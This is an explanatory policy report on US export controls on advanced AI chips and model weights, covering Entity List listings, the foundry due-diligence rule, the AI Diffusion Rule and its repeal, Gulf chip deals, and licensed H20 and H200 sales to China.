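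Gaps in the listing help explain why Zhipu could carry on. BIS attached no footnote to Zhipu's entry, so a foreign-made chip below the 3A090 thresholds could remain outside the EAR even if Zhipu was the buyer. The listing also did not by itself stop Zhipu from renting computing power, because renting a chip does not involve shipping it to the customer.

### Sophgo and the foundry rule

A listed company can also buy through an unlisted front company. BIS can privately warn a seller that a customer may be a front, and since 2024 it has been able to list an address shared by several suspicious companies. But someone has to notice the front first, and in Huawei's case nobody did until TSMC had made a large number of chips.

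In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors. TSMC traced the design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin equipment maker Bitmain, and stopped supplying Sophgo. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. BusinessWorld reported that Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

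BIS listed Sophgo and related companies, 16 in all, on the same day as Zhipu and gave them footnote 4 designations. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cites their part in developing chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, their sales to Chinese public security bodies, and a "risk of diversion to Huawei". BIS did not say that diversion had happened, although the die in Huawei's processor was strong physical evidence that it had.

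A foundry can't easily detect such a scheme. Its contract may forbid it from studying the customer's design, and even with the design file it can't readily tell how fast the chip will be. BIS's 2023 warning sign applied only above 50 billion transistors, but a controlled chip can have far fewer. A chip with a third of the circuits of the A100, which has 54 billion transistors, would have only 18 billion, yet the density test would still bring it under 3A090.a. The customer could also hire another company to package several of these dies together after they left the foundry.

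BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip must presume that it is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a if it comes from a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. The company can overcome this presumption in any of these ways:

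- **Approved designer.** BIS and other departments have vetted the chip's designer. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek.
- **Authorised designer.** The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and gives the foundry details to report to BIS. Since 13 April 2026 a designer has also had to apply for approval, and it keeps this status for only 180 days after applying.
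- **Transistor count.** The foundry packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies does the work, and certifies that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Sophgo is headquartered in Beijing, so it could not become an approved or authorised designer. BIS excludes such companies because it expects them to come under pressure to give foundries false information. TSMC would therefore have had to package Sophgo's chips or send them to an approved packager, which would have counted the transistors in the whole package. Three of the 18-billion-transistor dies would have had 54 billion, well over the limit. One alone would have passed, although its actual performance would still have required a licence. BIS accepted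 this risk because it considered a package below the limit very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip.

In November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised. The remaining options depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster.

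### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, to turn its dies into working AI processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of this memory to China and used the foreign direct product rule to cover the Korean suppliers too.

The control covers any HBM stack whose bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A typical HBM3-generation stack supplies 819 GB/s from about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS set the threshold low enough to cover every stack then in production. It announced the control on 2 December but did not require compliance until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers four more weeks to stock up. BIS had refused that kind of delay in 2022.

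BIS's reasons for controlling this memory are closer to AI safety concerns than its reasons for listing Huawei, Inspur or Zhipu. BIS warned in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that the AI models this memory supports could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support powerful cyberattacks. But a non-expert could misuse an American model just as well, and the control restricts only where the memory goes.

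### The 50% Affiliates Rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to deal with unlisted subsidiaries all at once. Its Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together held at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. An affiliate's own holdings also counted towards the 50 per cent.

Suppose that two listed companies own 30 and 25 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, and that the holding company owns 60 per cent of a server maker in Malaysia:

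- The listed companies' shares in the holding company add up to 55 per cent, so the rule covers it, even though neither of them owns half.
- Because the holding company is covered, its whole 60 per cent stake counts, and the rule also covers the server maker. The listed companies' economic share of the server maker is only 33 per cent (0.55 × 0.60).
- If one listed company sells 6 per cent of the holding company to an outsider, the total falls to 49 per cent, and the rule covers neither business.

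The threshold would have caught many subsidiaries but not all the important ones. Inspur Group owned only about a third of Inspur Electronic Information Industry, so BIS would still have had to list its main server business by name. Sellers would also have had the large burden of tracing the owners of each foreign customer. An affiliate could ask the committee to exclude it, but that required a unanimous vote to change its owner's entry.

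The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. China responded in October 2025 with wide controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. When the two governments agreed a trade truce at the end of that month, each suspended its new restrictions. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025.

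That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gave no reason, and the agency had not yet considered the public's comments on the original rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. For now, a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed company is on the Entity List only if BIS has named it.

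### Arguments about listing by name

Listing a company makes compliance easier because sellers can look up its name. A ban on supplying "factories that make advanced chips" requires them to find out what each customer does. Companies that commented on the earlier chip rules asked BIS to identify such factories, and BIS agreed that names would help. A listing also lets the government respond to one company's conduct without restricting a whole country, and it can include goods that performance thresholds don't cover.

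But companies can change their names and structures faster than officials can list them. BIS took two years to add Inspur's main server business, while registering a new company can take days. Sophgo was a real chip designer with its own products, which made it harder to spot than a shell company. The public reasons for a listing can also give too little detail for outsiders to judge. Zhipu denied the accusation against it, and BIS published no facts that would settle the matter. A listing also gives a company and its customers a strong reason to switch to Chinese suppliers, as Zhipu has begun to do.

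The effect of being put on the Entity List depends largely on what the company needs. Huawei needed an advanced foundry, and US law applied to every foundry that could replace TSMC at the same quality. Zhipu needs computing power, and the controls on advanced chips already applied to it as a Chinese company, so its listing took away much less.

The Entity List would be a poor way to regulate AI safety. The legal standard for listing is probably broad enough to cover a foreign developer that released a dangerous model, since the examples in the regulation are only illustrative. But listing the developer would not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The committee also has no set procedure for judging whether a developer has fixed the problem, and a single department could keep the company on the list for unrelated reasons.

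## The AI Diffusion Rule and the country deals that followed

Until January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for AI chips mainly to keep them from China and from countries where buyers might pass them on to China. In the last week of President Biden's term, it extended the requirement to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, capped the computing power that most countries could import and put the weights of the most advanced AI models under export control. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration has since settled some of the largest requests for chips by negotiating with individual governments.

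### Three groups of countries

BIS had based its earlier chip rules on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help a hostile military. The 2025 rule dealt with the large numbers of chips needed to train a frontier model. BIS wanted the biggest clusters built in places with a low risk of theft or resale. It argued that only a worldwide licence requirement would let it check every risky sale, since Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the sales needed no licence.

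The requirement covered the most powerful class of chips, those under paragraph a of 3A090. Its effect depended on the buyer's country:

- Eighteen partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, kept nearly free access. A company based in one of them could buy without a licence if it certified that it would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them out for training an outsider's frontier model.
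- China, the other D:5 countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.
- All other countries, well over a hundred, faced caps.

BIS chose the 18 partners because their governments had measures against diversion and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among them. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the capped group with India, Israel, Switzerland and the Gulf states. The partners' exemption depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going, so an Indian company could not use it for a data centre in London.

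### The caps in H100s

The rule states its caps in total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the basic cap for one country comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

The same division gives the other limits:

| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
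| The same, if the government gives security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, start of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The results are so close to round numbers that BIS probably chose the limits in H100s and then converted them. The caps limit total performance, so newer chips use them up faster. The basic country cap would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

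The small-order exception was for buyers such as universities and hospitals. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was within its yearly limit. These chips did not count towards the country's cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presumptively approve applications until the country reached its cap, and refuse them after that. Each application had to include a purchase order, and the licence normally lasted one year instead of four. Both rules made it hard to reserve part of a cap without a real sale.

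Fifty thousand H100s is about three times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. If a country had put its whole allowance into one cluster and run the chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a typical figure for a large training run, the cluster would have performed about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, the country could have trained a model at the rule's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. The cap would have left a country well behind the frontier by 2027 only if leading developers multiplied the scale of their training every year, as BIS expected.

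### Validated data centres

A company in the capped group could get far more chips by becoming a validated end user, a status BIS had opened to data centres in October 2024. An approved operator accepts security conditions and can then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The 2025 rule split the status into two kinds.

National status was for companies from outside the partner countries, and they needed a separate approval for each country where they wanted to build. BIS set these companies' caps about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Their chips did not count towards the host country's cap, and several validated companies could operate in the same country. India, for instance, could have had several times 50,000 H100s if enough of its operators had met the conditions.

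Universal status was for companies based in the United States or a partner country. One approval covered data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but BIS limited how the company could spread its computing power. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 outside the partner countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one non-partner country.

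The security conditions barred windows in the server area and required either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Staff with unescorted access had to pass background checks. The operator could not have ties to the armed forces of a D:5 country and had to remove advanced AI chips made by Chinese companies from its supply chain. It also had to report its chips to BIS twice a year.

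An applicant for national status had to explain how it would verify that its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel from a chip to a nearby secure server and back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server.

BIS also restricted what validated companies could do with the chips. The companies could run any model, but they needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the partner countries, or to rent out chips for another company to do so. This condition regulated training itself, which the thresholds in 3A090 had never done.

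### The control on model weights

Under a new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, exporters needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer has not published, if its training took 10²⁶ operations or more. The rule's notes explain how to count them for a simple model:

Operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training examples

As each example passes through the model, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in total. For a language model, each token counts as an example. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

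6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the threshold. BIS also anticipated that a developer could get round the count by training a very large model, using it to write training data for a smaller one, and exporting the smaller one. If more than 10 per cent of the smaller model's training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model to the smaller model's count.

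BIS chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because copies of weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

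BIS set a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the partner countries. It reasoned that a single leak could be permanent, since anyone who obtains the weights can copy them and send them anywhere. A company from a partner country could still store weights in most other countries if the facility was secure enough. An American developer could therefore keep its model in a data centre in India but could rarely give the weights to an Indian company. Indian customers could keep using the model over the internet, because the rule did not restrict such access.

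A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to the weights of foreign models trained on controlled chips. An Indian company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips at home would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

BIS left out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Published technology is generally outside the EAR, and BIS also argued that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups use open models to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and governments can examine them for dangers. BIS knew of no open model above 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones.

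This exemption for open models was hard to reconcile with one of BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights, which was that anyone holding a model's weights can more easily remove its safeguards. That is also true of open weights. BIS justified the exemption only on the grounds that open models were weaker, and it promised to keep monitoring them. Open models could also raise the threshold for controlling closed ones. BIS exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one, since a hostile buyer would have no reason to steal it. A Chinese company could therefore have freed American closed models from the control by publishing a strong enough open model.

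### How far it was a safety rule

In the preamble to the 2025 rule, BIS cited dangers that concern people who work on AI safety. It warned, as it had in its December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, that models could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and "support powerful offensive cyber operations". It also quoted an October 2024 national security memorandum in which Biden said harmful outcomes "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack sufficient protections.

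The binding requirements dealt with theft of model weights. Weights above the threshold had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to those devices. Any connection fast enough to leak all of a model's weights within six months had to run through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that returns only the model's answers. For a model whose weights take up one terabyte, that speed is 63 kilobytes a second. These storage requirements were to apply from January 2026.

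The rule's conditions on chips, data centres and weights did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Under the rule, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated models, only helped determine whether a closed model was less capable than the best open one. A developer could have trained a model far above the threshold in Texas and offered it to the public worldwide without testing it for safety. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told developers of models above the same threshold to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order a week after the diffusion rule took effect. California's safety law also uses this threshold.

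BIS justified the rule partly on safety grounds. It expected that slowing the spread of model weights and large clusters would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections. But the rule did not require anyone to do this work. Protecting weights is also part of AI safety, because someone who steals them can remove the developer's safeguards. The rule required more of developers on weight security than any earlier US export control.

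### Objections and replies

Chip sellers and cloud companies objected strongly. Nvidia called the rule misguided and argued that it would weaken American leadership by restricting ordinary commercial computing. Microsoft warned in February 2025 that customers in the capped countries would no longer trust American companies to supply them and would turn to China. Congress had acknowledged in ECRA that when one country imposes controls alone, buyers can turn to suppliers elsewhere.

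In early 2025, however, China had few AI chips to sell abroad. That June, the new head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and deliver most or all of them within China. Few capped countries could have replaced Nvidia in the short run. The risk was greater over five or ten years, because a government planning a national data centre programme would have good reason to support a second supplier if Washington could freeze its purchases at any time.

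Allied governments objected to the ranking. The European Commission argued that letting the whole EU buy chips without limits was in America's interest. The rule did let a government double its country's cap by giving security assurances, and it let American or French companies with universal status build in Poland. But BIS gave no country-by-country explanation of why, for example, Poland posed a greater risk than Spain. The list did political damage, and leaving out a NATO ally probably improved security only slightly.

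Others complained of the rule's complexity. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's guide for exporters, described the result as a "strictly regulated global ecosystem" and took several pages to summarise the exceptions. BIS had delayed compliance by four months and invited comments. It expected only about 800 extra submissions a year.

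Some critics thought the rule was too loose. Anthropic, which supported it, asked BIS to lower the limit for small orders because smugglers could exploit it. Thirty unrelated front companies, each ordering 1,700 H100s, could have obtained 51,000 without a licence in a year, which is more than the whole country cap. BIS would have received a certificate for each buyer, but a front company can sign a false one.

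### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some of it restated older BIS guidance, and exporters could not be sure which parts still counted. BIS finally repealed most of it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that dealt with remote access to chips. BIS stated there that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several exceptions and ECCN 4E091, which left the Commerce Control List without an entry written for model weights. (When the government restricted two of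 Anthropic's models in June 2026, it did so through a directive to that company.)

According to Morrison Foerster, two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived. One is an exception that lets private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Chips for the Gulf

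Exports of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had required licences since the October 2023 rule, and both countries wanted to build very large data centres. Trump visited the region the week BIS abandoned the diffusion rule. He and the UAE's president announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the press reported that the UAE might receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE agreed to prevent diversion of the chips and to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. The diffusion rule had not required such investment.

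The first large approvals for the two countries' own AI companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, which belongs to the Saudi state, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The GB300 is at least as powerful as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, so each approval came to at least:

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP, or about 80,000 H100s

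Each company could therefore buy more than the diffusion rule's basic cap for a whole country. But the rule would have let a validated company install the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027, so the negotiated approvals were not clearly more generous. The main difference was that Commerce published the rule's limits and conditions in advance for everyone. For G42 and Humain, it announced a quantity and said the companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. It did not mention testing the models they would train or run.

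An approval sets the maximum number of chips that can be exported and does not show how many have arrived. One of the clearest public figures for deliveries comes from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Measured by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s. Microsoft had also received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s.

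The administration also began to promote exports directly. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. Selected packages can receive government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Packages must include measures to secure the models and systems, and sellers still have to comply with export controls. The diffusion rule was mainly meant to manage the risks of American AI spreading worldwide, whereas the programme promotes that spread to keep other countries from depending on Chinese technology.

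In July 2026 the United States dropped its case-by-case licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE government and approved companies, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* reported (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and Amazon, Apple, xAI and other American companies operating in the UAE. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran, including during the US and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, along with its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investment there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presented the change as a reward for the UAE's help against Iran.

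These reasons have little to do with how well a data centre guards its chips, which had been the main test for validated companies under the diffusion rule. They may still be good reasons for trusting a government, but another country could hardly use them to work out how to qualify. As part of the change, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners. According to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026), it was the first Arab country to join. Saudi Arabia remained outside the group, and the licence requirement that BIS restored in November 2026 still covers it.

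## Licensed sales to China: the H20 and the H200

In 2025 the Trump administration began to license sales of some Nvidia and AMD chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. It first blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to need no licence, and then agreed to allow it for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 it made it possible to license the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, and put a 25 per cent tariff on it. Chinese companies have taken only a small part of what the US approved, largely because the Chinese government restricted imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

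### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia told investors that the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. TPP and performance density do not measure these features. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD also needed a licence for its own China chip, the MI308.

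Nvidia had little use for H20s that it couldn't sell in China. It first estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials and ended up writing off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived, and the letter prevented it from shipping another $2.5 billion.

In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all. The next month Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling these chips to China. He said he had first asked for 20 per cent. The legal basis was weak, because ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration published no regulation on the payment, and Nvidia told investors that officials had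 only "expressed an expectation" of receiving it. But the companies that might have sued had little reason to, because they wanted the licences.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, such as hidden features for tracking a chip or shutting it down from abroad. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter to 26 October 2025, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

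### The H200 and the 25 per cent tariff

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 per cent. The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory. BIS's rule of 15 January 2026 put the announcement into effect.

The government takes its share of H200 sales as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the United States charges a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips have to pass through the United States because the BIS rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from there and requires a laboratory there to test them first. On a chip worth $27,000, roughly the price the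 press reported for Chinese buyers, the tariff would be $6,750. The tariff also avoids the most obvious objections to the earlier 15 per cent arrangement, since an import duty is neither a licence fee nor, on its face, a tax on exports.

### Which chips qualify

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and the total bandwidth to its memory is below 6,500 GB/s. TPP is speed times bit length, so the manufacturers' 16-bit speeds without sparsity give:

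H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

AMD MI325X: 1,307 × 16 = 20,912

Nvidia B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is 0.4 per cent below the TPP limit. BIS names it and the H200 as its two examples of qualifying chips, so the agency probably set the limit at 21,000 to include the MI325X. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 exceeds the TPP limit by 71 per cent and the bandwidth limit by 23 per cent, and still faces a presumption of denial.

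These two limits alone would not exclude every possible Blackwell chip. The B200 has two dies joined together, and a version with one die would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, which is inside both limits. However, according to the rule's opening summary, the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The binding text doesn't repeat that condition, but it ties the number of chips a seller may send to China to the number it has sold to Americans. A new chip that Nvidia designed only for China, like the A800, H800 and H20, would therefore start with an allowance of zero.

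### The conditions on each sale

An applicant has to certify the following, with supporting data:

- The processing performance it ships to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to users in the United States in the same product, counted from the product's launch to the date of the application.
- The exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, existing or new, and will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
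- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal will confirm the chip's specifications before export. It may test a sample from each batch.
- The chips are not for military or weapons uses, and no military user or company on the Entity List will buy them or use them remotely.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers, and the applicant has described them to BIS along with the physical security of the site.
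- BIS has a list of the intended remote users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.

The volume limit is looser than it sounds. If American customers had bought a million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China at once, even if American orders had since stopped. The limit also applies to each product separately, so sales of the MI325X do not use up the allowance for the H200.

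The promise about American supply is hard to check. It allows for "normal lead times", and when demand exceeds supply, a long wait may be normal. The foundry clause doesn't mention high-bandwidth memory, which is also scarce. An H200 has six stacks and a B200 has eight, so the memory in 600,000 H200s would be enough for 450,000 B200s. If a memory shortage delayed an American order, the seller would still be breaking its promise not to cause delays, but someone would have to show that the Chinese sales had caused the shortage.

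The ban on remote use goes further than the Entity List, which does not by itself stop a listed company from renting chips. Under these licences, a Chinese cloud company that buys H200s may not rent them to Zhipu.

### The conditions and model safety

None of the conditions requires anyone to assess or limit what a model trained on the chips can do. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, describes the laboratory tests as a check on the product's "performance and security". Under the rule, however, the laboratory confirms only technical specifications, such as TPP, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. A Chinese company could meet every condition and then train a model that helps its users build a biological weapon, as long as those users were not forbidden parties.

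The licence conditions restrict what happens to a model after training if the buyer rents out computing power. Without BIS's approval, neither the buyer nor its customers may pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the licence. They also may not give military users or listed companies remote access to such a model. Read literally, the clause on weights would prevent the large Chinese cloud companies from publishing open-weight models that they trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download them. The rule does not discuss open models, and it is unclear whether BIS intended this result or how it would enforce it. The clause restricts who gets the weights, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

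### How many chips China received

Beijing was reluctant to allow H200 imports from the start. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but none had received any chips. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that in July the department also cleared a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms to buy Nvidia and AMD chips. That month Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026)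 reported that his estimate included Hong Kong.

The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Deccan Chronicle in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. If all ten companies had the same ceiling, the licences covered up to a million chips. Beijing allowed imports case by case (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), so each delivery to the mainland needed both governments' approval.

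Beijing told the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland, to leave room there for Chinese chipmakers. It named Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland, as a permitted destination. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China covers it. Chips for a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia would be harder to license, because the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries.

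AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, but did not say why shipments had stopped or whether the halt was permanent.

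The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the number of stored chips. At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost around $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or the press figure may include chips that customers had only ordered. Nvidia's own figure is more reliable. The licensed sales made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The tariff on them would have brought the US government at most $600 million.

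The gap between the number of chips licensed and the number delivered matters greatly to a Chinese developer. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 100,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model, in about 29 days, while 10,000 would take about 290 days. A company can combine H200s with other chips it owns or rents. In 2026, Beijing's import policy limited the supply of H200s to the mainland far more than Washington's licences did.

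### Dependence on American technology

The main argument for the sales is that they keep China's AI industry dependent on American suppliers. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Kessler argued in January 2026 that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In an April interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

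Selling H200s to China could plausibly hold Huawei back. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large training system to Huawei's chips takes skilled engineers a long time. A company that can buy H200s has less reason to switch. Huawei then loses revenue and demanding customers who would find the faults in its software.

Beijing seems to take this risk seriously, since it kept chips that its companies badly wanted out of the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. But this also weakens the argument as a guide to policy, because even when Washington allows sales, Beijing decides how many chips its companies may use and where. It can let in enough to relieve the worst shortages and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. China would then get useful computing power without becoming much more dependent.

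### Giving up scarce compute

Opponents reply that advanced chips are in short supply, so each one sold to China is one fewer for other buyers. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that American firms "should not have to wait in line behind customers in countries of concern". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects on military grounds. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, he calls advanced chips the foundation of future advanced militaries.

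The harm from the sales depends on their size. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had between them in August were too few to matter much to American buyers, but a million would have added a lot to China's computing power. The strongest version of the concern is that China's factories can't yet make enough advanced chips, so an H200 mostly adds to the country's total compute rather than replacing a Huawei chip. The dependence argument requires Nvidia's sales to replace Huawei's, but while Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can make, Nvidia could sell a great many chips without taking a customer from Huawei.

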